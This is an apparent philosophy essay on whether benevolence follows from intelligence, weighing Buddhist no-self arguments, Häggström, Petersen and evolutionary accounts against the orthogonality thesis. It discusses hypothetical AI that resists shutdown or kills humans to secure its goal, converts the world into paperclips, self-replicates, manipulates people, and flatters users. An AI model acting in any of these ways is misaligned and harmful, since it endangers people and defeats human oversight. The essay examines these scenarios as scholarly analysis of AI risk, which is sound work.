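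Measuring intelligence by the size of an agent's goals might be a reasonable explication for biologists. They could use it to compare a cell with an organ or a dog, which an IQ test can't do. The measure is not very exact yet, and it would rank a brilliant chess player with no other interests below a mediocre town planner. Including benevolence would take it much further from the ordinary concept of intelligence, since people see no contradiction in calling some swindlers highly intelligent. It would also make the concept less useful. A family hiring an accountant wants to know whether he is clever and whether he is honest, and they couldn't reliably work out either from a single combined score.

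*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure of computational capacity that doesn't mention goals, and answers the objection that this merely redefines the word. It claims to measure intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, meaning a real category in nature like gold, and otherwise to measure a real physical quantity that still helps to explain things. Doctor and colleagues could say something similar about the cognitive light cone. But if the light cone is a useful quantity and not a natural kind, it may not be what other people mean by "intelligence", and a discovery about it would then not contradict what Bostrom says about planning.

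Other redefinitions mainly influence people's feelings. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how someone can change what a word describes while keeping the approval or disapproval attached to it. For example, people admire a well-read person and call him cultured. If a critic says that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, he is trying to move their admiration to people who have that quality.

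"True intelligence is compassion" works in the same way. It encourages people who admire intelligence to admire compassion, which is mostly harmless and may even do some good. But people who read reports that machines are becoming more intelligent every year, and have learned that intelligence is compassion, may conclude that machines are also becoming kinder. Those reports are about planning and problem-solving, so they don't support this conclusion. Doctor and colleagues don't draw it themselves, since they urge people to build compassion into machines, but a reader could easily draw it from their slogan.

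*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the problem by using two words. It reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for judging whether the goal is worth pursuing, and it accepts that either can exist without the other. It acknowledges that wisdom is harder to measure, because intelligence has benchmarks while the evidence about wisdom comes from individual cases. Doctor and colleagues could have called their proposal "wisdom as care" and still recommended the bodhisattva vow as a principle for designing AI, without appearing to deny the orthogonality thesis.

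### Müller and Cannon's charge against the AI-risk argument

Some critics think it is the people worried about AI who use "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal but never reflects on whether the goal is good. If they are right, the argument fails for the same reason as the one about light feathers, because it uses one word in two senses.

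Müller and Cannon also consider what happens if both premises are about general intelligence. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, and act on the revised goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand might decide that this isn't a good way to spend his life. They ask what would prevent a mind far superior to ours from doing the same. They don't think the orthogonality thesis is credible for general intelligence without very substantial new arguments.

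In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI would be able to reflect on its final goals, though he isn't sure how often it would. To compare goals, it would need a standard, and the only one it would have is its current goal. If a paperclip maximizer wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually decide not to change. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a benevolent agent: Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want the deaths that would follow.

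In Häggström's view, the exceptions are mostly bargains. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if its captive agrees to value ecosystems instead. The paperclip maximizer would agree, for the sake of the paperclips. So it can change its final goal, but this gives no reason to hope that it would come to see that goal as mistaken.

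Müller and Cannon also discuss an AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI say that it might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that it could consider the idea. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins, the idea is false, and greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false things. If the phrase means less pleasure and more suffering, the AI could see that the idea is true and not care.

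Part of Häggström's reply is poorly supported. When someone asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow goal, he answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. This makes it almost impossible by definition for reflection to change a final goal, and he later admits "a bit of circularity" in the answer. People's final goals do seem able to change. A man who spends thirty years trying to get rich and then loses interest in money may have wanted it for its own sake.

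Müller and Cannon still have a harder task than Häggström, because the orthogonality thesis only requires that some possible agents keep their goals. People revise their goals, which shows that some general intelligences do so, but not that all of them must. Nor does it show that the revisions lead towards benevolence, since some people reflect on their goals and become more ruthless.

"General" also has two meanings in this dispute. It can mean that a mind understands many kinds of things, or that it is willing to give up its own aims. An AI would need broad understanding to escape human control, and as Müller and Cannon point out, a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. But it is hard to see why a machine that understood people, computers and power stations well enough to escape would also have to be willing to give up its aims.

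Häggström accepts that a superintelligence would have to be moral if three conditions held. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and any agent that learned them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. Even if it were, he notes, it wouldn't necessarily save us. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

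Dung argues that philosophers who accept the last of these conditions often mean something weaker by it. On their view, nobody sincerely judges that an action is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Suppose a machine writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. These philosophers would say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, not that its behavior is impossible. As in the burglar example, this changes how we describe the machine but doesn't protect its victims.

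Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that superintelligent agents might settle on one of several end points as they revise their goals. The orthogonality thesis is right if almost any goal is a possible end point, and the Tall Order is right if the only one is the goal that morality prescribes. But if there were ten end points and none included concern for others, the orthogonality thesis would be false and no superintelligence could stay benevolent. Christiano thinks that most plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news. Refuting it could therefore establish intelligence as care only by also showing that the remaining goals were benevolent.

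### Which readings of intelligence as care conflict with the thesis

If Doctor and colleagues mean only that compassion is one way to become more intelligent, their claim doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom can agree that a compassionate person has good reasons to learn.

They might instead be defining an agent's intelligence as the size of the largest goals it can pursue. Bostrom's sentence would then be false as written, because no superintelligence could be limited to goals as small as a tick's. But this definition doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer, whose goals are as large as anyone's.

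Great capability may not require a wide final goal. Bostrom describes a superintelligence whose final goals concern only its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from across the universe to build defences for the planet and computers to plan how to use it better. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might use the same resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. If the cognitive light cone includes instrumental goals, both machines have enormous cones, and highly capable agents may well tend to have them. If it includes only final goals, both machines have small cones despite being highly capable. Either way, the size of their cones doesn't make them care about other beings.

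A third reading makes benevolence part of the definition of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is then false of "intelligence" in this sense, but the relabelling test shows that this leaves open whether capability can go with any goal. The definition therefore gives no reason to think that a highly capable machine would be safe.

Only a claim about capability could refute the orthogonality thesis. Doctor and colleagues come closest to making one when they hypothesize that superintelligence requires care. If "care" means striving, they are probably right, but this is compatible with the thesis because a paperclip maximizer also strives. If "care" means concern, the hypothesis contradicts the thesis, but it rests on their doubtful argument about the passive knowledge-seeker, which does not apply to a paperclip maximizer because the maximizer is not passive.

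A better argument would have to identify some ability that an agent without concern for others could never have. Showing that minds need concern in order to develop wouldn't be enough. Even if only a mind raised with affection could learn to understand people, someone might still be able to change what it wanted afterwards. Armstrong imagines taking the mind of a charity worker devoted to saving lives in distant countries and replacing that aim with making as many paperclips as possible. He admits that this is speculative, but doubting that anyone could carry out the operation wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. One would have to show that no mind could keep the charity worker's skill at raising money and organising shipments without her concern for the people she wanted to save.

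## Would an agent that sees no fixed self have to care about everyone?

An agent might be unable to understand itself accurately without caring about others. Buddhists hold that no single, lasting self owns a person's experiences or controls her actions. Doctor and colleagues report a traditional claim that understanding this is enough to undermine selfishness and bring concern for others' happiness. If the claim is true of every possible mind, an agent that cares about no one must be wrong about what it is. A superintelligence would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it would probably care about everyone.

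Their own argument against the self starts from the idea of controlling one's mind. Someone with perfect control would decide on each thought before having it. But to decide on a thought, she would already have to think it, and she would need a further controller to choose that earlier thought, and so on without end. They conclude that people can't control their thoughts from moment to moment, though they can gradually change what they tend to think. In their account, people who believe in a controlling self assume that this self deserves special care. Someone who has recognized that no such self exists still perceives herself and others as individuals, but she cares for all of them as naturally as she once cared for herself.

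This could be a psychological claim, that the insight changes how people feel, or a claim about reasons, that anyone who accepts no-self would be irrational to favour herself. Śāntideva, an Indian monk and philosopher of the late seventh and eighth centuries, argued for the claim about reasons.

### Suffering without an owner

His argument comes in the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long poem on how to live as a bodhisattva. He begins by asking what is so special about him that he should protect only himself, when everyone dislikes suffering equally. A selfish person has an obvious answer, which is that her own suffering hurts her and other people's does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, scholars now call his reply the Ownerless Suffering Argument. It has roughly six steps:

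1. People take trouble now to prevent suffering that they will feel only later.
2. The person who will feel that suffering is not strictly the same as the person who prevents it.
3. A person is like a queue or an army, a useful name for many things and nothing over and above them.
4. So suffering has no owner, and none of it can matter more because it is "mine".
5. The only reason to prevent suffering is that it is suffering.
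6. So if there is reason to prevent any of it, there is the same reason to prevent all of it.

Śāntideva has rebirth in mind in the first two steps. His readers avoided evil deeds partly to escape hell in their next life, yet the body that would burn there was not the one they had, and its pain did not hurt them now. The point also applies within one life. A man of thirty may give up smoking to spare himself lung disease at seventy. He can't feel the breathlessness he would have at seventy, just as he can't feel his neighbour's. If he ignores his neighbour's suffering for that reason, he should ignore his future suffering too.

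An early commentator, Prajñākaramati, explains the third step with a line of ants. From a distance the line looks like a continuous thread, but it is only ants, one behind another. Similarly, a person is a series of momentary experiences and a collection of bodily parts. Śāntideva also considers the reply that everyone should deal with his own pain. He answers that a hand protects a foot, although the pain in the foot does not belong to the hand.

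He anticipates someone who asks why anyone should prevent suffering at all, and answers that nobody disputes that it should be prevented. In the translation on the Tsadra Foundation's web page about this verse, *8.103*, he adds that if suffering is not something to avoid, people should not avoid their own either. His argument therefore leaves a choice between preventing all suffering and preventing none.

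### The dispute over the argument

In *Altruism and Reality* (1998), the scholar of Buddhism Paul Williams argued that this reasoning fails and would even destroy the bodhisattva's path. He considered two things Śāntideva could mean by denying that the sufferer exists. If Śāntideva denies only a permanent soul, ordinary people still exist, and a woman who agrees that she has no soul can still keep the last painkiller for herself because her own head aches. If he denies that people exist in any sense, there is nobody to be selfish, but also nobody for a bodhisattva to help. Williams also found the idea of a pain that nobody feels unintelligible.

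Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, connect the problem with a disagreement between Buddhist schools. In the older school, Abhidharma, only momentary events are ultimately real. Persons are composites of these events, so they are real only by convention, as armies are. A moment of suffering is one of the basic events. The argument looks promising on this view, because suffering is ultimately real while the boundaries between people are only conventional.

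But Śāntideva belonged to a later school, Madhyamaka, which holds that nothing is ultimately real. On this view, pains and persons both exist only by convention. Priest and colleagues reply that if we can disregard the difference between two people because it is only conventional, we can disregard their suffering for the same reason.

They also find a gap in the comparison with one's future self. A man's present self is causally connected to his later self, which is why he wakes with a hangover if he drinks too much tonight. Nobody else is connected to him in that way. But causation alone can't justify his special concern for his later self, since his smoking may damage his daughter's lungs as well as his own. He has to say which kind of causal connection matters, perhaps the one that carries memory and character, and explain why it matters so much.

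Mark Siderits, another of the Cowherds, defended Śāntideva in a review of Williams's book in 2000 and in later work. On his view, treating a long series of experiences as one person is a useful convention. A woman can brush her own teeth more easily than her neighbour's, so there is less toothache overall if each looks after her own. Everyday self-interest is therefore still justified as a division of labour. But because the convention's purpose is to reduce suffering in general, it doesn't justify ignoring a neighbour she could easily help. This is a good answer to Williams's woman with the painkiller if she accepts that purpose. If she thinks the convention exists to serve her, or has no purpose at all, she has no reason to give up the pill.

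The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab's reading of the passage doesn't require denying that people exist. As Priest and colleagues reconstruct it, suffering is bad in itself and therefore a reason to act. A person could treat her own suffering as a special reason only if she were special in some morally relevant way. She isn't, because all sentient beings want happiness and dislike suffering. Ignoring pain because someone else feels it is as arbitrary as ignoring pain because it lies in the future. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Peter Singer have made similar appeals to impartial reason.

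Priest and colleagues think this version begs the question. They ask whose suffering is bad, if suffering is bad in itself. Anyone who answers "everyone's" has already accepted the conclusion, and an egoist will refuse to give that answer.

They also consider reading the verses as instructions for meditation. The chapter is about meditation, and the passage opens by telling readers to meditate on how alike they and others are. On this reading, Śāntideva assumes that impartial compassion is worth having and gives people a way to acquire it. Garfield takes a related view in *What Is It Like to Be a Bodhisattva?* (2010), treating Śāntideva's ethics as training in how to see. In his view, selfish people mistakenly experience themselves as the centre of the world, and correcting the mistake changes what they notice, feel and do. That may well describe how a sympathetic person changes, but it would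 not persuade someone who saw no value in compassion to begin with.

Susan Wolf raised a further objection against Derek Parfit, who held a similar view of persons. She argued that even if persons are only collections, it doesn't follow that people should change what they care about. A football fan who realises that her team is only its players, staff and history can keep supporting it. Harris, who compares Śāntideva with Parfit, thinks that Wolf's objection works against both of them as it stands, but that Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering help Śāntideva to answer it. Those claims may well make self-interest less attractive, since a woman who expects to lose everything she works for has less reason to put her own projects first. But they give her no similar reason to take up other people's projects, which won't last either.

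### Impartiality and indifference

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds, so that an agent who understands no-self cannot rationally favour herself. It is still unclear how she should treat everyone else. We can represent an agent's concern by giving each being's welfare a weight and having the agent rank outcomes by the weighted total, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …, where *h* is how well a being fares and *w* is the weight on its welfare. Impartiality means all the weights are equal.

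| Agent | Weight on its own welfare | Weight on each other being's welfare | Impartial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bodhisattva | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paperclip maximizer | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Impartial tormentor | −1 | −1 | Yes |

An egoist can become impartial by raising the weight she gives everyone else's suffering to 1 or by lowering the weight she gives her own to 0. The view that there is no fixed self gives her a reason to make the weights equal, but not to choose any particular weight. Śāntideva fills this gap by remarking that nobody disputes that suffering is worth preventing. This is reasonable when he is addressing people, since almost all of them already dread their own pain and would find it very hard to stop doing so. But a rare hermit could let his own wounds fester and ignore other people's without being inconsistent.

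The argument doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, because the first step describes an agent that tries to spare itself future suffering, and the maximizer doesn't do this. It protects itself only because it can make more paperclips if it keeps running, and it would melt down its own processors if that produced more in the end. It has no special regard for itself that it could extend to others or recognise as arbitrary. It might understand the doctrine of no-self perfectly, accept all of it, and still keep making paperclips.

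In Abhidharma terms, a paperclip is a composite and so no more ultimately real than a person. The machine could accept this and still want more paperclips in the ordinary sense, just as a general can want a larger army without believing that an army is anything more than its soldiers. If the machine instead concluded that only ultimately real things matter, and so lost interest in paperclips, it would be left without a goal, but that would not make it benevolent.

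Śāntideva uses Buddhist metaphysics to loosen people's attachments as well as to widen their concern. In the ninth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, he argues that since everything is empty, there is nothing to gain or lose, and he asks what anyone could like or loathe. Someone who applied this to her neighbour's happiness as well as her own might become calm and help nobody. Śāntideva would regard that as a failure, but he needs something besides emptiness to explain why.

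Laukkonen and colleagues run into the same difficulty in designing an AI around Buddhist principles. They write that insight into no-self "logically equates" others' suffering with one's own, and they call this a relatively robust safeguard against deliberate harm. The safeguard would work for an agent that already minded its own suffering. They later acknowledge that emptiness and non-duality "may not alone ensure benevolent motivations", and they warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone grasps these ideas without becoming compassionate, so they add boundless care as a separate principle. In their mathematical sketch, the AI's model includes a variable for other beings' well-being, and the designers choose a high setting for how strongly the AI responds to others' distress.

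The order of events in the 2022 paper supports the same conclusion. Doctor and colleagues describe a bodhisattva who takes the vow out of loving care and then, on the basis of that commitment, gradually cultivates insight into no-self. Since she already cares, the insight only has to remove the favouritism that kept most of her concern for herself. This is a plausible account of how a kind person becomes kinder, but a machine that started without concern would have none for the insight to extend to others.

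*Death and the Self* (Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield, 2018) compared Tibetan monks with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most firmly that a self continues through time, and the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monks feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that a stranger could live longer. This doesn't refute the traditional claim, because believing a doctrine is different from the direct insight that Buddhists seek in long meditation. But a superintelligence that had only read about no-self and found it convincing might be in the same position as those monks.

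### What a larger self owes to outsiders

The *Bodhicaryāvatāra* also suggests overcoming selfishness by enlarging the self instead of recognizing it as an illusion. Priest and colleagues explain that an older, much shorter version survives, and that the verses on ownerless suffering seem to be later additions. The older verses compare the world to a single body whose parts look after one another and encourage the bodhisattva to identify with other people, while the later ones reject the self. Priest and colleagues doubt that the two approaches can easily be reconciled.

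The biology in the 2022 paper resembles the older verses, because joined cells work for a larger self without becoming less selfish. Levin had already written in 2019 that healthy cells and cancer cells are "equally selfish", but that a healthy cell defends a self that is larger in space, time and complexity. In experiments he describes, researchers made the pigment cells of genetically normal tadpoles behave like a spreading cancer only by changing the electrical state of a specific group of cells. Other experiments used electrical changes to stop human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results support the idea that a cell's cooperation depends on its connections, but they give no sign that connected cells acquire a new kind of motive.

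This matters most for whatever is still outside. Levin says a cancer cell treats the rest of the body as its external environment and, like all living things, exploits its environment for its own benefit. But a healthy body has an external environment too. A lion's cells cooperate with one another, but this doesn't protect the zebras it hunts. Immune cells will attack a donated kidney even when the body needs it to survive. Similarly, pirates may share their food and risk their lives for one another, and this loyalty makes them more dangerous to the merchant ships they attack.

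So when a self grows, it protects some former outsiders but may become a stronger opponent to those still outside. The paperclip maximizer could grow this way without including any people. It might link millions of factories so closely that each responded to a fault in another as if the fault were its own. The factories would then form a single enormous self in Levin's sense, and people would still be part of its environment.

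Laukkonen and colleagues hope that an AI with a non-dual outlook would see no fundamental line between its own welfare and that of people, societies and ecosystems. They suggest it would then be hard to use as a weapon, because attacking others would mean attacking itself. People would be well protected if the AI cared about each person's welfare as much as people care about their own. But being part of a larger self doesn't guarantee that. Bodies look after their parts because of what the parts do for the whole. As a hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers die so that the fingers can separate, and a surgeon will amputate a gangrenous foot to save the patient. An AI that saw people as parts of itself in this way might protect a person only while that served the whole.

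Śāntideva's image of the hand and the foot has the same limit. As Priest and colleagues point out, the hand has reason to help the foot because both belong to a body that functions as a unit, whereas people seem to have interests of their own. Care as concern requires those separate interests to count for their own sake. Doctor and colleagues ask what it means to merge with other selves and whether we want to, but leave the question open.

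### Ending suffering by ending the beings who suffer

An agent that cared about ownerless suffering would at least want to prevent it. But if that were all it wanted, it could succeed completely by painlessly killing everyone. R. N. Smart raised this problem in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), as an objection to the view that people should try to minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on that view the ruler would have a duty to use it.

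The objection also applies to stress in the technical sense. A dead creature has no gap between its current state and the state it works towards, and Doctor and colleagues write that goals cease to exist when a self shrinks to a point. A machine with the goal of minimising the total stress in the world could therefore remove everything capable of stress. The paper discusses someone who wants to turn all universes into nothing, but he wants this in order to be happy, and Doctor and colleagues reply that his wish is narrow and dull. That reply would not stop a destroyer who wanted to relieve everyone else, and he would be much closer to the bodhisattva.

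Traditional Buddhists can answer that the plan wouldn't work, because death leads to rebirth and everyone's suffering would continue in other lives. This is a complete answer for people who believe in rebirth, but a machine might not believe in it, and the answer doesn't explain what would be wrong with the plan if it did work. Early Buddhist texts also list the craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering, which is a reason not to want annihilation for oneself. But the ruler might feel no such craving and use the weapon out of pity.

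Śāntideva offers a better reply in his other major work, the *Śikṣāsamuccaya*. There he writes that bodhisattvas break their vow unless they work both to stop all beings' present and future suffering and to bring about all their present and future happiness. Suppose that the rest of a woman's life would contain 10 units of suffering and 30 of happiness. Someone who wanted only to reduce suffering would count her painless death as a gain of 10, but someone who also valued happiness would count it as a loss of 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this passage as perhaps the earliest clear statement of utilitarianism, about a thousand years before Jeremy Bentham.

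But this reply depends on how much suffering and happiness her life would contain. If it would contain 30 units of suffering and 10 of happiness, her death would be a gain on either view, and Buddhists often describe ordinary existence as full of dissatisfaction. Śāntideva, in the same passage, requires bodhisattvas to cause a small pain when it prevents a great one. Counting happiness as well as suffering creates a new danger. Simon Knutsson points out in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that someone who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering might have to kill everyone if happier beings could replace them. A superintelligence might well be able to make such beings.

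Buddhists can also say that a bodhisattva wants each person to awaken, not just to have a good balance of feelings. Nobody can awaken after the ruler has used his weapon, unless there is rebirth. Buddhists can appeal to the precept against killing too, though Mahāyāna writers have allowed exceptions. In one well-known story, a bodhisattva who captains a ship kills a robber, both to stop him from murdering five hundred passengers and to save him from going to hell for it.

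The most natural objection to the ruler is that he doesn't care about the people he kills. If he wanted them to fare well for their own sakes, he would treat their pain while they lived and ask them whether they wanted to go on living. But this objection works only if there are people for whose sake he could act, and the Ownerless Suffering Argument derives impartiality from the claim that suffering belongs to no one. Śāntideva could accept the Madhyamaka view that people are conventionally real, and a bodhisattva could then care about each of them. But then Williams's woman with the painkiller could again ask why she should care about anyone else's headache.

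## Could wide goals make benevolence more likely without guaranteeing it?

Even if wide goals don't guarantee concern for others, agents with wide goals might be benevolent more often than agents with narrow ones. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this because it concerns which minds are possible, not how common they are.

Wide goals make universal benevolence more likely in one trivial sense, since universal benevolence requires them. Suppose that out of a thousand capable agents, a hundred have goals covering the whole universe, and five of those hundred are universally benevolent. An agent's chance of being universally benevolent is then 5 percent if its goals are that wide and zero if they aren't. But universal tormentors need wide goals too, so wide goals also make an agent more likely to be one of them. Wide goals would be reassuring only if benevolent agents made up a large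 share of the hundred.

The share of wide-goal agents that are benevolent depends on where the agents come from. Asking what fraction of all possible minds are kind means little, because there is no agreed way to count them. The question makes more sense for minds that reason well, that people would build, or that would survive competition with others.

### Reasoning from the point of view of the universe

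Singer (1981) argued in *The Expanding Circle* that reasoning pushes people towards impartial concern. The Prindle Institute's *Demographics, Refugees, and Immigration* explains how, using the example of a man who thinks that he may steal his neighbours' apples but that they may not steal his. His neighbours will ask what makes him so special. "Because I am me" won't satisfy them, so he needs a reason that doesn't depend on who he is. Once people are used to giving one another such reasons, they can ask what makes their own tribe so special.

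The book's epigraph is from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Lecky thought that different ages share a tendency rather than a single moral standard, and the claim at issue here is also about a tendency.

The blog post *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reproduces the passage that comes closest to linking concern with scope. According to the passage, the circle can justifiably stop growing only when it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect. A Bronze Age villager could affect a few hundred people and their animals. A superintelligence that could reach other galaxies could affect anyone living there, so by this standard it should take them all into account. The standard requires equal consideration of similar interests rather than equal treatment. A mouse's pain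 counts as much as a similar human pain, but a mouse has no interest in education to consider.

The standard sets how far concern ought to reach, but actual concern can fall far short of it. In the same passage, Singer wrote that the expansion of the circle to animals was "only just getting under way". People had farmed animals for thousands of years by then, so their power over animals had grown much faster than their concern for them.

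The process also relies on two things that a machine might lack: a need for others' goodwill and an existing love for someone. The apple thief has to answer his neighbours because he lives among them and needs their goodwill, but an agent strong enough to take every apple could ignore the question. The circle in Lecky's history starts with a family. People who already love someone can come to see that it is arbitrary to stop there, but a paperclip maximizer loves no one to begin with.

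Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, had an argument that doesn't depend on having neighbours. As de Lazari-Radek and Singer explain, he thought that people can reason their way to an objective standpoint, detached from their own, which he called "the point of view of the universe". But he also defended two principles that can conflict. According to Suikkanen, who reviewed their book on Sidgwick, prudence requires people to aim at their own good over their whole lives, while benevolence requires them to promote the good of everyone. A woman who could save a stranger by giving him a kidney, at some risk to herself, may be unable to satisfy both. Sidgwick never found a satisfactory way to resolve the conflict, although as a utilitarian he would presumably have wanted benevolence to take priority.

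De Lazari-Radek and Singer think they can resolve the conflict between self-interest and the general good. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Point of View of the Universe* reports their argument that evolution can't explain why anyone would think they should promote the general good, so people must have discovered that principle through reason. Evolution can easily explain why people look after themselves, which gives us some grounds to distrust the feeling that self-interest is especially rational. If they are right, a machine that reasoned better than we do and had no evolutionary bias might see the case for benevolence more clearly than any human.

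Evolution may explain universal benevolence indirectly. People could have evolved sympathy for those around them and, separately, a dislike of inconsistency. Someone with both might extend her sympathy to everyone without discovering any truth about what all rational beings should do. A machine that disliked inconsistency but had no sympathy would not become benevolent in this way.

If there are moral truths, however, a capable mind could plausibly find them, just as mathematicians learn about prime numbers, which nobody can see or touch. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he left the machine's initial goals to its designers.

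Häggström's Tall Order makes clear that finding moral truths would not be enough, because a machine could know that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel. A moral realist, who believes in such truths, can answer that these truths give every agent a reason to act, whatever that agent wants. That may be so, but a mind can have a reason and fail to respond to it, so the realist would have to show that capable minds usually respond.

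Most humans are moved by the suffering of others, at least a little. If engineers could build machines that shared this disposition, wide goals might make them kinder, because an agent that plans for the whole planet has to learn about many beings and would encounter more suffering. But having wide goals doesn't give a machine this disposition, and without it, the same knowledge would make the machine better at manipulating people.

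### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) starts from the difficulty of defining a paperclip, not from moral truths. He asks whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when used. He also asks whether an ordinary clip still counts if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips.

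Unlike a machine that supplied one office, a machine that converted planets would have to settle most of these questions. Programmers couldn't answer them all in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

Petersen sees why it might look impossible for a machine to revise its final goals. As Häggström also noted, the machine needs some standard to judge its goals by. That standard then seems to be its real final goal, and without one any revision would be arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His solution is coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. For example, the machine would have to change a goal that both requires and forbids very short paperclips, or a goal of making paperclips from a material that turns out not to exist.

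One design he discusses assigns a probability to each possible meaning of the goal, then picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a machine assigns a 70 percent probability to only usable clips counting and 30 percent to any bent wire counting. It can make either 100 usable clips or 300 useless bits of wire. The clips are worth 100 on both interpretations. The wire is worth 0 on the first and 300 on the second, which averages to 90, so the machine makes the clips. If it could make 400 bits of wire, the average would be 120 and it would make the wire. At a very large scale, the machine could therefore act on the wrong interpretation even if it assigned that interpretation a low probability, unless the designers limited how much quantity could count.

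Petersen brings in ethics by asking whose goals the machine should fit together. Software can copy itself, merge with other software and swap memories, so there may be no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants. Bostrom suggests that we might track such systems by "teleological threads", which follow a set of goals from one agent to the next. Petersen adds that these threads also lead back to the machine's designers. They presumably wanted paperclips to hold paper together, so the machine would aim to make useful ones, which requires leaving some people and paper alone.

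One objection is that the designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss. Petersen replies that her goals also have predecessors, and that the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and other humans' goals. It would end up looking for coherence among all creatures' goals, which he thinks "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

The last step is the weakest. Suppose a man hires an arsonist to burn down "the Hendersons' place". The arsonist may have to find out which house his client means and whether to burn the barn too. He has to understand his client's purposes to do that, but he doesn't have to give any weight to what the Hendersons want. The absence of a sharp line wouldn't change this, just as we can tell Everest from a mound in a park without a sharp line between hills and mountains. A machine could give its designer's goals a great deal of weight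 and a stranger's almost none.

Coherence alone doesn't favour kindness. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore relies on his view that a superintelligence would believe the boundaries between agents are blurred. That belief might make it see others as on a par with itself, but, as with the Buddhist arguments about no-self, it would still need to have some concern already before it could extend that concern to others.

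Petersen gives only "about a 30% chance" that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument needs six claims to be true together. He thinks Bostrom should accept five of them, and he adds the sixth himself. If each claim were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 82 percent for all six to have a 30 percent chance of being true (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30).

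Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the machine would have little to interpret, and he says that "we would still be in serious trouble". A simple goal can be as wide as any other. A machine whose goal was to fill the galaxy with one precisely defined object would have less to interpret than one whose goal was to run a single hospital well. Petersen's argument therefore depends more on how complicated a goal is, and on whether the machine learns it from people, than on how much space and time the goal covers.

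### What selection favours

Even if almost any goal is possible for an intelligent agent, some goals may be much more likely to arise and last. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that an intelligent agent needs many values just to decide what deserves its attention. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without working out what would happen if it swallowed.

The paper illustrates the need for such shortcuts with chess. A player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside the board offers far more possibilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that a machine that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish thinking, and that scenarios in which it destroys humanity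 are "astronomically implausible".

But chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. They too use shortcuts, such as estimates of how good a position is, all of which serve that goal. A paperclip maximizer could likewise develop shortcuts for finding ore, generating electricity and dealing with governments. The paper points out that shortcuts for one kind of problem often don't work for another. This suggests that the machine would need a great many shortcuts or would have to be good at learning new ones, but not that any of them would have to involve kindness.

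The paper says that natural selection promotes selfishness, since an organism first sees others as rivals. It doesn't claim that selection favours kindness in general. It also warns that AI systems able to copy themselves might compete with people for electricity and evolve values that conflict with ours.

The paper is more hopeful about large language models, because people select them for usefulness and they learn human values along with human language. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" is much more likely to produce "morally wrong" than "OK". Experiments must determine how reliably such models behave well. But the paper acknowledges that selection for usefulness can produce flattery, and that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions.

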